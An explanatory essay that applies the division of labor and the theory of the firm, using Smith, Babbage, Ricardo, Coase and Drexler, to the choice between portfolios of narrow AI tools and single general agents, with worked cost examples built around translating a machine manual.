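# Division of labor and the theory of the firm as models of AI tool portfolios

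## What is compared: a portfolio of narrow tools and one general agent

Division of labor means splitting a job into tasks that different workers do. The theory of the firm is the part of economics that studies why some of those workers have the same employer while others sell their work to each other. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar questions, because they can give a whole job to one capable system or split it among several systems that each do a part.

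A *narrow tool* is an AI system built or set up to do one kind of task. A translation model that beat every human translator would still be a narrow tool, because "narrow" describes the range of tasks, not ability. A *tool portfolio* is a set of narrow tools that together do work none of them can do alone. A *general agent* is one AI system that plans and carries out a whole job across many kinds of task.

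### An equipment manual in ten languages

Suppose a company makes packaging machines, writes its manual in English and sells in ten countries with ten languages. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (tekom Europe, *New Machinery Regulation*, 2023), requires instructions in a language that users can easily understand, as determined by each member state. So somebody has to translate the manual, check the translations against the English, and typeset ten versions in which the longer German sentences still fit beside the drawings.

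Human translators already split this job more finely than that. The international standard *Translation services* (ISO, 2015) lists translation, check, revision, review, proofreading and final verification as separate steps.

With a portfolio, the company uses one tool to translate, another to compare each page with the original and another to lay out the pages. It also needs a *coordinator*, the person or system that splits the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. With a general agent, an employee uploads the English file and asks for ten finished manuals.

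Real arrangements often mix the two. A general agent can coordinate a job, sending the Finnish pages to a translation service and doing the rest itself. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a study of companies that sell AI products for fields such as law and accounting, describes agents in this role, as the integrator that customers had been unwilling to hire. The choice between a narrow tool and a general agent therefore comes up at each step of a job as well as for the whole job.

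### What "specialized" can mean

People apply the word "specialized" to AI systems for largely unrelated reasons, and which economic theory applies depends on the reason.

The system may have different *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. The usual way to change them is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on data from one task or field. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) documents one case in detail. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3, a family of general models, on translated text, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for translations that score well. On MetricX, an automatic measure of translation error where lower is better, the fine-tuned model with 12 billion weights scored 3.60, compared with 4.04 for the untuned model with 27 billion.

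Human evaluation does not support the MetricX result, in which a small specialist beat a generalist more than twice its size. MetricX was one of the rewards in training. When professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, the small fine-tuned model did better than the large untuned one in only two pairs, tied in one and did worse in seven. The evidence for a gain at equal size is stronger. The fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model beat the untuned version in seven pairs and roughly matched it in the two pairs with German as the target language. It did worse from Japanese to English, mostly because it got names wrong.

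Newer figures show a wider gap in computation. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents a translation-only model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The model averaged 88.5 out of 100 on general translation tests, against 88.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, a general model that needs more than thirty times the computation. The team designed the AI system that graded the tests, though a second automatic grader also ranked Hy-MT3 above every other model that answered directly.

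This result depends on the general models answering directly. General models that reason before answering did better, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scoring 92.1, but reasoning typically takes from several times to more than ten times as much computation. On long texts that demand specialist knowledge, Hy-MT3 trailed Qwen3.8-Max 88.9 to 92.3 even when Qwen3.8-Max did not reason, and the team suggests that larger models have more room to store facts. Fine-tuning for translation therefore currently gives translations close to the best ones with less computation. They may still not be good enough for a manual full of torque settings. On 5,000 real-world samples, the team's grader found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of Hy-MT3's outputs, which is a fair reason to keep the checking step.

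A system can also be specialized without changing its weights, by giving the same model different instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one way to do this with "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files. The agent starts with only each skill's name and a short description. If a skill seems relevant, the agent reads the full instructions, then opens other files or runs scripts as needed. The machine maker could write a typesetting skill containing its page template, a rule that warnings stay beside the part they concern, and a script that counts the drawings in each language version.

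A model is specialized for a task by the procedure it receives, and a job title alone does very little. In experiments on data-analysis tasks with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports no gain from telling the model it held a professional role. Instructions written by experts did help. A tool that supplied a profile of the dataset did less well than the instructions, and on one dataset it steered the model toward features it could not use.

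Here the difference between a portfolio and a general agent is small. The company could build a portfolio by setting up copies of one model as translator, checker and typesetter and passing files between them. Or it could use a single general agent that loads the three folders in turn. The portfolio's copies have an advantage over human colleagues. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, that copies of one model share the same weights and can pass on their complete working state, while a person has to summarize.

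Finally, "specialized" can describe a service that a separate company owns. Microsoft and the Chinese company iFlytek both sell machine translation for use in other firms' software. Who owns a tool does not depend on how it became good at its task. TranslateGemma is an open model, so the machine maker can run it on its own computers or pay another firm to run it. The Finnish text could be the same either way, but paying another firm adds a price, a contract and somebody else to hold responsible for errors.

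The division of labor deals with weights and instructions. It is a way to judge whether splitting the manual into tasks gives a better or cheaper result, regardless of who owns the parts. The theory of the firm deals with ownership, specifically which of those tasks the company should keep in-house.

### Fixed and marginal cost

A *fixed cost* stays the same however many units a producer makes. Google's team paid one to train TranslateGemma for 200,000 steps before anyone used it, and the machine maker pays a smaller one to write its typesetting skill. A *marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit, such as the computing bill for adding an eleventh language.

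Under the Tencent team's rule of thumb, the marginal compute is two operations times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates. If one language version runs to 100,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 600 trillion operations, and a model with thirty times as many needs 18 quadrillion. Over ten languages the gap grows tenfold, but that saving alone never makes up for the compute used in training. A narrow tool that takes a lot of compute to train and little to run has to be used a lot to make up the difference.

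Few users have that volume on their own, which is why they have tended to buy software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a vendor can spread the cost of development over many customers, while a customer that builds for itself cannot do so in the same way. A subscription also includes updates and support. Cheap labor from coding agents might change this, if the agents can adapt, verify and maintain a tool in addition to writing it.

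### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a workman inside a company moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to, whatever has happened to wages. Economists often describe people and materials as following prices instead. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can direct production without any organization. He answered that using the market has a cost, and that a firm saves part of it by replacing many separate bargains with one agreement under which the worker follows directions within limits.

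Economists now call the cost of using a market a *transaction cost*. It covers finding a supplier, agreeing on terms, checking the work and enforcing the agreement. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), adds settling disputes. When the machine maker buys Finnish translation from outside, it has to find a service that accepts its files, agree on a price and on who may see unreleased designs, check pages that nobody in the office can read, and argue over the bill if a wrong figure forces a reprint.

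Hydari and Muzaffar adapt these costs to software. Searching for a supplier becomes comparing which services offer a capability and how well. Enforcement becomes checking that each call to a service returned a correct result, and tracing the fault when it did not. Bargaining mostly reduces to agreeing on data formats, since one service may write dates month first and the next may expect the year first. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that general agents now do much of this work cheaply, so customers can assemble separate services where they used to buy a finished bundle.

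The *make-or-buy decision* is the choice between doing a task inside the firm and buying it from another firm. For the machine maker, it means choosing between running a translation model on its own computers and paying a translation service by the page. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), applied the same idea to the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. The basic trade-off comes from Coase's account of where a firm's boundary lies, which later economists extended considerably.

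### The comparison

A general agent has one obvious advantage over three narrow tools. It sets up once, reads the manual once, and uses what it learned about the machine while translating when it comes to check and lay out the pages. Economists call such savings *economies of scope*: one producer makes several things more cheaply than separate producers would. A portfolio gives some of that up. It also pays *hand-off costs*, meaning whatever the company loses or spends when work passes from one system to another, including explaining, checking and repairing errors. And if outsiders own the tools, it pays transaction costs on more contracts. A portfolio wins when

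**gain from specialization > lost economies of scope + hand-off costs + contracting costs.**

Each term is the difference between the portfolio's cost and the general agent's. The general agent also needs a contract and makes mistakes, so only the extra contracts and repairs count against the portfolio. It is easy to count the same cost under both hand-offs and contracting. One way to separate them is to ask which costs would remain if the company owned every tool. Converting a translated file for the typesetting tool would still take effort, so it is a hand-off cost, while negotiating liability would no longer be necessary, so it is a contracting cost.

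In an invented example, narrow tools save a company €900 per manual in computing and error correction, but hand-offs cost €300 per manual. If the company buys the tools as services, contracting costs another €200 per manual, and the duplicated set-up that a general agent would avoid costs €6,000 a year. If it runs the tools itself, it has no extra contracts but spends €12,000 a year on set-up and maintenance.

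| Manuals a year | Gain per manual | Costs per manual, bought tools | Costs per manual, own tools | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €900 | 600 + 300 + 200 = €1,100 | 1,200 + 300 = €1,500 | General agent |
| 20 | €900 | 300 + 300 + 200 = €800 | 600 + 300 = €900 | Bought portfolio |
| 60 | €900 | 100 + 300 + 200 = €600 | 200 + 300 = €500 | Own portfolio |

On these numbers, the general agent is the best choice below 15 manuals a year, bought tools are best between 15 and 30, and tools the company runs itself are best above 30. Only volume affects the choice, because the quality of the tools is the same in every row.

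Progress in AI does not settle the comparison, because a better general model competes more strongly with a portfolio of narrow tools but can also coordinate one at lower cost. If general agents improve until the gain from specialization falls to €500, bought tools do not pay off at any volume, and the company's own tools pay off only above 60 manuals a year. If instead the gain stays at €900 and a capable agent takes over as coordinator, cutting the combined hand-off and contracting costs of bought tools from €500 to €100, bought tools beat the general agent from eight manuals a year.

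The sections that follow examine these terms one by one, beginning with the gain from specialization.

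## Why people specialize, and which reasons carry over to AI

Economists have given several reasons why people produce more when each does part of a job than when each does all of it. Some depend on human bodies and lifetimes, which software does not have. Others require only that resources differ in cost, and those apply to AI with little change.

### Practice, switching and machines

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book I, Chapter 1), Adam Smith described a small workshop where ten men shared the roughly eighteen operations of making a pin. They made more than 48,000 pins a day, or about 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. He attributed the difference to practice, the time saved by not switching between kinds of work, and machines, which he thought people invent more readily when they focus on a single operation.

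Smith's evidence on practice came from nail-making. A blacksmith new to the work could make two or three hundred nails a day, and one who made them now and then up to a thousand, while boys who had never had another trade made more than 2,300. Each boy did the whole job, from blowing the bellows and heating the iron to forging the nail, so his speed came from sticking to one product, not from splitting the work into steps. Smith's pin comparison mixes the effects of practice and splitting the work, because his lone pin-maker is also untrained. A machine maker could likewise use a single AI tool, trained on manuals, for every step from translation to page layout, and get the benefit of practice with no hand-offs.

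An AI model does not get better at translating by translating, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The nearest thing to practice is fine-tuning, which improved Google's translation models, but by much less than the gain Smith described. Practice can also stop helping. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) analyzes a model in which a skill improves linearly with practice until the learner masters it, and then stops improving. With 10,000 units of practice, a learner can master one skill if mastery takes 10,000 units, or ten skills if it takes 1,000. As long as no practice goes to a skill the learner has already mastered, every way of dividing it gives the same total improvement, so specializing has no advantage over diversifying. If general models already do a task about as well as anyone can, the advantage of a narrow tool for it has to be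 lower cost.

The time lost in switching tasks matters even less for AI. Smith's country weaver spent time walking from his loom to his field and sauntered a little before starting again. A general agent that has finished translating can start on the layout as soon as it has read the template. Changing equipment also takes time, however. Large workshops in the 1830s kept one lathe for cutting cylinders and another for facing surfaces because adjusting a delicate tool took so long. A computer that runs three models with different weights has to keep all three in memory or load them in turn, while a single general model changes task by reading new text. So at low volume, switching is now a reason to prefer one general model to a portfolio.

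Smith also argued that workers who specialize in a task are more likely to invent machines for it. He told of a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that it would open by itself and he could go and play. A later editor of the book considered the story mostly myth, and Smith himself credited many inventions to machine makers and to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything. A general agent can write a script for a repetitive step the first time it meets one, without years of practice at that step, and other copies can reuse the script. By the 1830s an American inventor had built a pin-making machine that cut, pointed and headed the wire, combining steps that Smith's workmen had divided.

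### Paying for skill only where a step needs it

The English mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), complained that earlier writers had left out the most important reason that dividing labor saves money. An employer who divides a job into steps can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs, instead of paying one worker all day for the skill that the hardest step requires.

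Babbage calculated how much dividing the work saved in wages when making pins. A pound of pins took a little over seven and a half hours of labor and cost about 13 pence in wages. More than half of the time went to fixing the heads, which paid 1 shilling 3 pence a day (a shilling was 12 pence). The steps that paid over 5 shillings a day took about a seventeenth of the time. If the best-paid man, who whitened the pins for 6 shillings a day, had done every step, the wages would have come to about 46 pence. Dividing the work therefore cut the wage cost by more than two thirds, even though Babbage assumed this man would be as fast as the others at every step.

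That assumption makes the argument fit AI well. A large general model may match any narrow tool at every step and still be wasteful for the easy ones, because each use takes more computation. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, 50 of them hard, and a large model needs 30 units of computation per step where a small one needs 1. Using the large model for every step takes 30,000 units. Giving the 950 easy steps to the small model reduces the total to 2,450, if the company knows in advance which steps are easy. Hy-MT3's advantage in translation is about that large.

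Babbage's argument is a reason to use cheap workers, however, and cheap workers need not be specialized. In a pin factory they usually were, but in AI a small general model could also do the easy steps, and fine-tuning is only one way to make a small model good enough.

Babbage thought the principle held for mental work too. His example was a set of mathematical tables that the French government commissioned from Gaspard de Prony. According to an account Babbage reprinted, de Prony got his plan when he opened Smith's book at the chapter on pins. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine tenths of that last group knew no arithmetic beyond that. Babbage reports that they were usually more accurate than the people who knew more, though he gives no count of errors.

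### Comparative advantage when compute is scarce

David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a producer who is better at everything can still gain from trade. In his example, England needs the labor of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal still gains by making wine and buying English cloth, because the men it would put on cloth could make more than enough wine to pay for it. A country has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of the other good to make it than its trading partner does.

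Suppose the machine maker owns two servers, and only the large one can run a general model. The small one runs a weaker model that is slower at both translating and checking.

| | Pages translated per hour | Pages checked per hour | Translations given up per page checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large server | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| Small server | 60 | 12 | 5 |

If a large server and a small server each translate and check their own pages, the large one finishes 40 pages an hour and the small one 10. If the small server only translates and the large one only checks, together they finish 60 an hour. That is a fifth more than the 50 they finish working separately, even though the small server is slower at both tasks.

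Ricardo's result depends on labor and capital staying in their own country, and for AI models it depends on the servers staying as they are. A company that rents chips by the hour can run either model on the same chips, so it has no reason to give work to a model that is worse at everything per dollar of computation. Comparative advantage is a reason to use weaker tools during a shortage or on hardware a firm already owns, but it offers little help in deciding which tools to build.

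Ricardo took the differences between producers as given. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, start from identical workers and argue that most differences between people at work come from specializing. AI tools that share a base model literally start out identical.

### One body, few skills

Sherwin Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, gave the reason that depends most on having a body. Learning a skill costs the same however often the learner uses it afterwards, so the return grows with the hours of use. Suppose learning either tax law or patent law costs a lawyer €60,000 and makes each hour spent practicing it worth €30 more. A lawyer who learns one and practices it 1,800 hours a year earns an extra €54,000 a year. Learning both costs €120,000 but still brings in an extra €54,000 a year, because the lawyer has the same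 1,800 hours to divide between them.

A lawyer might learn a second field in case tax work dries up. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard (2004) build a model in which some people remain generalists for this reason, because they can move to whichever field is busy and earn a steadier income. In the model, demand is more predictable in bigger markets, so more people specialize. Their data on thousands of American law offices in 1992 are consistent with this but don't prove it. In offices with no associates (salaried junior lawyers), 45% of lawyers worked mainly in one field, compared with over 80% in offices with at least one associate per partner.

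People have a reason to learn few skills because hours spent using one skill can't be spent using another. This reason mostly disappears for AI, since one copy of a model can answer tax questions while another answers patent questions. Idle time also matters less, because rented chips can serve other customers when tax work is slow. Rosen's argument still applies to the fixed cost of learning, which somebody has to recover through use.

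### How many calls pay for a narrow tool

Smith wrote that the extent of the market limits the division of labor, since nobody can live by making only nails in a village that needs few of them. Similarly, a fine-tuned tool needs enough calls to recover the cost of making it. Suppose the tool costs $100,000 to make, including collecting and checking examples, and each call costs 1 cent, compared with 3 cents for a general model. It saves 2 cents a call, so it needs $100,000 ÷ $0.02 = 5 million calls to break even.

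If a 200-page manual in ten languages takes 2,000 calls, the machine maker's 60 manuals a year take 120,000, and the tool would need more than forty years to break even. A translation company with a hundred such customers would make 12 million calls a year and break even in five months.

The tool also has to break even before a general model catches up, so how quickly it gets used matters more here than its quality at launch. At 20,000 calls a day, it needs 250 days. Suppose that after 180 days, when it has recovered $72,000, a new general model appears at 2 cents a call. The saving drops to 1 cent, and recovering the remaining $28,000 takes another 140 days instead of 70. If the new model costs 1 cent and is as good as the tool, the company never recovers the $28,000.

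### The burden of knowledge

In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2005), Benjamin Jones argued that technological progress makes people specialize. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by learning narrower fields, so each can do less alone and relies more on teams. Jones derived six predictions from this model and found evidence consistent with all six in data on individual inventors.

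New knowledge sometimes replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. *against the burden of knowledge*, an essay replying to this argument, gives the example of astronomy, where improving on Copernicus meant replacing circular orbits with ellipses and required no knowledge of Ptolemy's system. The burden can therefore fall when a theory is replaced, but this does not explain away the pattern among inventors.

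A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it isn't limited by schooling time. But it has limited room to store knowledge, which may be why Hy-MT3 fell behind on specialist texts. Larger models can store more but cost more to run. As the world's knowledge grows, people need more years of school, while models need to be larger and so cost more per call. This strengthens Babbage's reason for not using large models for easy work.

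### When generalists do better

Edward Lazear's 2004 "jack-of-all-trades" model explains why some people should stay broad. Specialists earn according to their best skill. Entrepreneurs have to handle the product, the accounts and the staff, so they earn according to their weakest skill, multiplied by a premium the market pays for the combination. With two skills and a premium of 1.2, someone who scores 9 and 3 earns 9 as a specialist and 3.6 as an entrepreneur, while someone who scores 6 and 6 earns 6 as a specialist and 7.2 as an entrepreneur.

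The manual works the same way, because perfect Finnish does not help if a warning is beside the wrong part. But a company can combine tools more easily than a person can combine skills. If a general agent scores 8 at translating, 8 at checking and 5 at layout, the manual scores 5. Adding a layout tool that scores 9 raises the manual to 8, while even the best translation tool would leave it at 5. When the weakest step determines the result, a narrow tool is worth buying only for that step.

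Anderson's *Specialists and Generalists* (2011) reviews mixed evidence about people. Entrepreneurs tend to have wider experience than employees, while patients tend to do better with specialists. Her model gives conditions under which each type does better. In an example with two fields of three skills each, a specialist learns all three skills in one field, while a generalist learns only two skills because getting started in a second field takes extra effort. If everyone can try every problem, specialists always do better because they get three attempts to the generalist's two.

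Generalists can outperform specialists when people may work only on problems from fields they have studied. Suppose three quarters of the problems belong to one field and each skill fails half the time. A specialist in that field solves 66% of all problems, and a generalist solves 75%. If each skill fails 90% of the time, the specialist solves 20% and the generalist 19%, so specialists do slightly better on hard problems.

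A company with AI tools does not face this choice in the same form, because it can own a specialist for each field and send every problem to the right one. This would solve 87.5% of the problems in the easier case and 27% in the harder one. The company would have to train two tools and know which field each problem belongs to, and each problem would have to belong to only one field. When Anderson lets a single problem have parts from different fields, it can be better to be a generalist even if everyone is free to work on every problem.

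The value of specializing also depends on how fast a field changes. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and led the world in some areas of theoretical mathematics. When their work became widely available, those areas suddenly moved faster, while others did not. The study found that generalists performed best where change was slow, while specialists gained the advantage where it sped up and became more desirable as collaborators there.

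One proposed reason people specialize is that deep expertise lets them use new results at the frontier. This reason probably does not carry over to a narrow AI tool with fixed weights, which learns nothing after training. In a fast-moving field, a general agent that can read the latest papers may have the advantage, and a narrow tool has less time to recover its cost before it goes out of date.

### Does specialization only reflect human limits?

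*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay about economists' views of AI, argues that people collaborate because nobody can hold all knowledge, live long enough to master everything, or copy a trained skill to someone else. AI systems can share weights, so the essay predicts that a single general system will absorb what specialists can do. As evidence, it claims that the leading general models are also the best at almost every task, and that specialized models that beat them in medicine or law lose their lead within months.

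The argument is right about Rosen's and Jones's reasons. The translation tests mostly support it on quality too, but not on cost. Seb Krier, whose post prompted the essay, had already pointed out that running a model costs money and that a model can read only a limited amount at once. The essay replies that a general system can learn to turn its own intelligence into good products, but that doesn't lower the cost of running it.

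Readers of the essay objected that even identical copies need different information. One copy needs a company's internal documents, another needs a client's files, and no copy can hold everything. The essay's defense was that most of what a worker knows belongs to the profession, which a general model already has, and that the rest is small enough to summarize. Which side is right depends on whether the information specific to each job grows faster than models' capacity to take it in. If future models learn on the job by changing their weights, a copy that had spent a year with one client could become a little like Rosen's lawyer, because copies could drift apart until they can no longer simply share what they learn.

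The comparison in the essay's title also weakens part of its argument. In most people the left half of the brain handles most language processing, so the two halves divide labor without prices or contracts. Hy-MT3 uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, which is a division of labor inside one model. The essay gives good reasons to expect less trade between AI systems, but weaker reasons to expect one undivided system to do everything.

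Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took almost the opposite view in 2019 while discussing Drexler's proposal of many separate AI services. He thought people are mostly general and only a little specialized for their jobs. AI services could specialize much further, pool what they learn across many users and run on models far larger than a brain, though people might still use less power and learn from fewer examples. He is right that AI can be narrower than any person, since even a full-time translator can also cook and recognize faces. But pooled learning and size help general models just as much, so only the saving in computation favors narrow tools.

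The tool can still save money if computation gets cheaper. Suppose $60,000 of its $100,000 cost was computation and the rest was people's time. If the price of computation halves, the tool costs $70,000 to make and saves 1 cent per call instead of 2. It then needs 7 million calls to pay for itself, up from 5 million.

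## Shared knowledge and the cost advantage of general models

The break-even calculations so far include the cost of training a narrow tool, but only the cost of renting the general model. Someone also paid to train the general model, and whether that money would have been better spent on many narrow models depends on how much their tasks have in common.

### One producer or two

Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, gave economists the usual test. Write C(x, y) for the cost of making an amount x of one good and an amount y of another together, and C(x, 0) or C(0, y) for the cost of making only one of them. There are economies of scope when

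**C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).**

Power companies saved money in this way when electric motors reached American factories. Induction motors supplied 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and half of it by 1920, according to Knowledge Problem's *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated*. Factories ran the motors mostly by day, so the companies could power them with the generators and wires they already used for lighting. If separate plants for lighting and motors cost €10 million and €8 million, and one plant for both costs €11 million, the shared plant saves €7 million.

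The saving has to come from something the products share. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, give machines, know-how, a management team and a brand as examples. They measured the effect with surveys from 1974 to 1977, in which large American manufacturers reported which costs belonged to a single line of business and which served the whole firm. In the average line of business that used shared inputs, shared management and marketing costs were 270% higher than the line's own. Yet they estimate that halving the shared inputs would lower the average firm's revenue by only 3.4%, and by 4.0% in firms with ten or more lines. Firms can often replace a shared input with a dedicated one, such as by giving each product its own sales manager.

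Knowledge is harder to replace, and it doesn't wear out or run out of capacity. A motor running at dusk takes power away from lamps, but two factories can use the same chemical formula at once. Ding (2023) built a model of American manufacturing around this property and found that economies of scope are concentrated in industries that depend on knowledge, such as electronics, aerospace and medical equipment. A language model is an extreme case because it consists almost entirely of knowledge.

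### Why one model can serve many tasks

A model that translates manuals needs a command of English grammar, some knowledge of what a torque wrench does, and the ability to recognize that "never" reverses an instruction. A model that summarizes leases needs most of the same abilities and a few others. Developers build these shared abilities by training a model to predict enormous amounts of text, and they need to do this only once.

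Suppose the core costs $90 million to train and each field, such as law or medicine, adds $5 million. A law model and a medical model trained separately cost $95 million each, or $190 million together. One model for both costs $100 million. For ten fields, separate models cost $950 million and one general model costs $140 million. Adding an eleventh field costs the owner of the general model $5 million, while a newcomer would pay $95 million.

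Before large language models, it was natural to imagine a separate model for each task, trained from scratch with as little computation as the task allowed. Eric Drexler's report on AI services came out in 2019, shortly before the language model GPT-2. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a 2025 essay on his site AI Prospects, he wrote that he had no idea how strong and general such models would be. Because a general model is expensive to build but cheap to extend to new tasks, many tasks become affordable at about the same time, which also makes progress lumpier than Hanson expected of separate services.

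The cost argument for general models only covers tasks that draw on the core of shared knowledge. A vision model that checks bolts for cracks, for example, doesn't need knowledge of contract law. Drexler noted that the strongest models for speech recognition and vision in 2025 had about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest for robot control had about 0.1 billion, while the strongest language models had hundreds of billions.

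### Drexler's arithmetic

Drexler still thinks that specialization will win, mainly because training costs rise so fast with model size. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Developers who want the best result for their money increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so doubling the parameters roughly quadruples the cost.

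If cost grows with the square of size, the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead buy 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have 5,000 billion parameters in total, ten times as many as the single large model, and the 10,000 would have 50,000 billion. Drexler adds that the small models produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar when they run.

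Adding up the parameters of all hundred specialist models overstates how much they know, because some of their knowledge is the same. A model specialized in heart disease and one specialized in bridges both need to read English and reason. If this shared core takes up 30 billion of each model's 50 billion parameters, each has 20 billion for its own field. The hundred models then hold 100 × 20 + 30 = 2,030 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, which is about four times the general model's capacity rather than ten.

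The same sum works for other sizes. If the budget pays for one model of size M, it also pays for (M/m)² models of size m. With a core of size c, their distinct capacity is

**(M/m)² × (m − c) + c.**

| Size of each model (billion parameters) | Models for the same budget | Capacity if they share nothing | Capacity with a 30-billion core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 910 |
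| 60 | 69 | 4,140 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,030 |
| 40 | 156 | 6,240 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | none, too small for the core |

Capacity peaks when each specialist is twice the size of the core, here 60 billion parameters. Smaller models use too much of their capacity repeating the core, which rules out the ten thousand tiny models in Drexler's comparison. The result also depends heavily on the size of the core. If the core takes 200 billion parameters, the best split is two models of about 354 billion each, which together hold 507 billion, practically the same as one general model. The 30 billion used here for the core is only an assumption, since parameters are not labeled as core or field. Larger models also tend to reason better, which a count of stored knowledge leaves out.

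The supply of training text sets another limit. A common rule of thumb, from Google DeepMind's work in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A 500-billion-parameter model then needs 10 trillion tokens, while a hundred 50-billion-parameter models need 1 trillion each. Even if all of them reuse the same general text for the core, each still needs some 400 billion tokens about its own field. Bloomberg, a financial data company with decades of archives, collected 363 billion tokens of financial text for a language model it trained in 2023. Few fields could supply that much, and a model trained on less text leaves part of its capacity unused.

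Changes in model design have also reduced how much specialists save in running costs. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", the design that lets Hy-MT3 run on a tenth of its parameters at a time. Drexler is right that this does not change how training cost grows with size, but running cost depends on the number of active parameters. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026, republished by O'Reilly) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. It therefore needs less computation per token than a 50-billion-parameter specialist that uses all its parameters. Specialists can use the same design, so they keep an advantage, though a smaller one than a comparison of total sizes suggests.

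Drexler himself names the costs that have held specialization back so far. Somebody has to choose the fields, collect good training data and judge the results, and the people who can do this are in hospitals and engineering departments rather than AI companies. AI developers mostly improved what they could evaluate themselves, above all software. They found it easier to buy more computation than to organize a hundred groups of experts. Drexler expects AI assistants to remove much of this cost by guiding experts through the process. That is plausible, but the same assistants also make general models easier to improve.

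### Training the core once and specializing on top

Fine-tuning avoids most of the duplication, because a hundred specialists can start from one trained model. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method, each specialist needs to add very little. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary fine-tuning can change them all. LoRA keeps that table fixed and trains two thin ones, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The model adds their product to the original table. Together, the two thin tables contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the full table.

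If each specialist adds 1% to a 50-billion base, a hundred of them need 50 + 100 × 0.5 = 100 billion parameters, compared with 5,000 billion for a hundred separate models. A hosting company can also keep one copy of the base running for everybody and load each customer's small addition when a request comes in. Rosenblat points out that this spares customers from renting their own expensive chips. But half a billion parameters leave much less room for new facts than 20 billion do, so LoRA suits a house style or a fixed procedure better than a large body of specialist knowledge.

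The developer of a base model gets the economies of scope in training, and every specialist built on that model benefits from them. A company that runs three fine-tuned tools instead of one general model loses only the savings within its own job, such as reading the manual once. The cost of training general knowledge is therefore a strong argument against building specialists from scratch, but a weak one against fine-tuned specialists.

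Developers of scientific models already build specialized models from general ones. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins, by further training a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data gave predictable gains on protein tests, so specialized models benefit from scale too. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life scientists, combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5 with extra skill in medicinal chemistry and genomics, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. Tasks within a specialty can also share a model. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, describes a single model that handles both ordinary language and protein sequences, replacing separate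 models for understanding and designing proteins.

Evidence on how often businesses fine-tune models is mixed. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happist* lists companies that have trained openly available models further on their own data, including Thomson Reuters for law and tax, the legal software company Harvey, and the insurer Travelers for underwriting. But Andrew Ng, who runs several AI companies, wrote in *Compact Vision-Language with Open Weights, Faster Learning, Diffusion in Few Steps*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter, that the vast majority of applications his teams build use no fine-tuning, though it was critical for a small minority. Both can be true, since Forrester, a consultancy, was looking for custom models, while Ng was counting everything his teams made.

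### Finance, medicine and mathematics

Bloomberg's model, BloombergGPT, had 50 billion parameters, and slightly more than half of its training text was financial. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, report that it beat GPT-3 on tasks such as judging the tone of news about a company's shares, but did less well than GPT-3 outside finance. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about two weeks before Bloomberg published its results, then beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks too. Because Bloomberg had trained the general core itself, it paid the whole fixed cost just before a better core went on sale.

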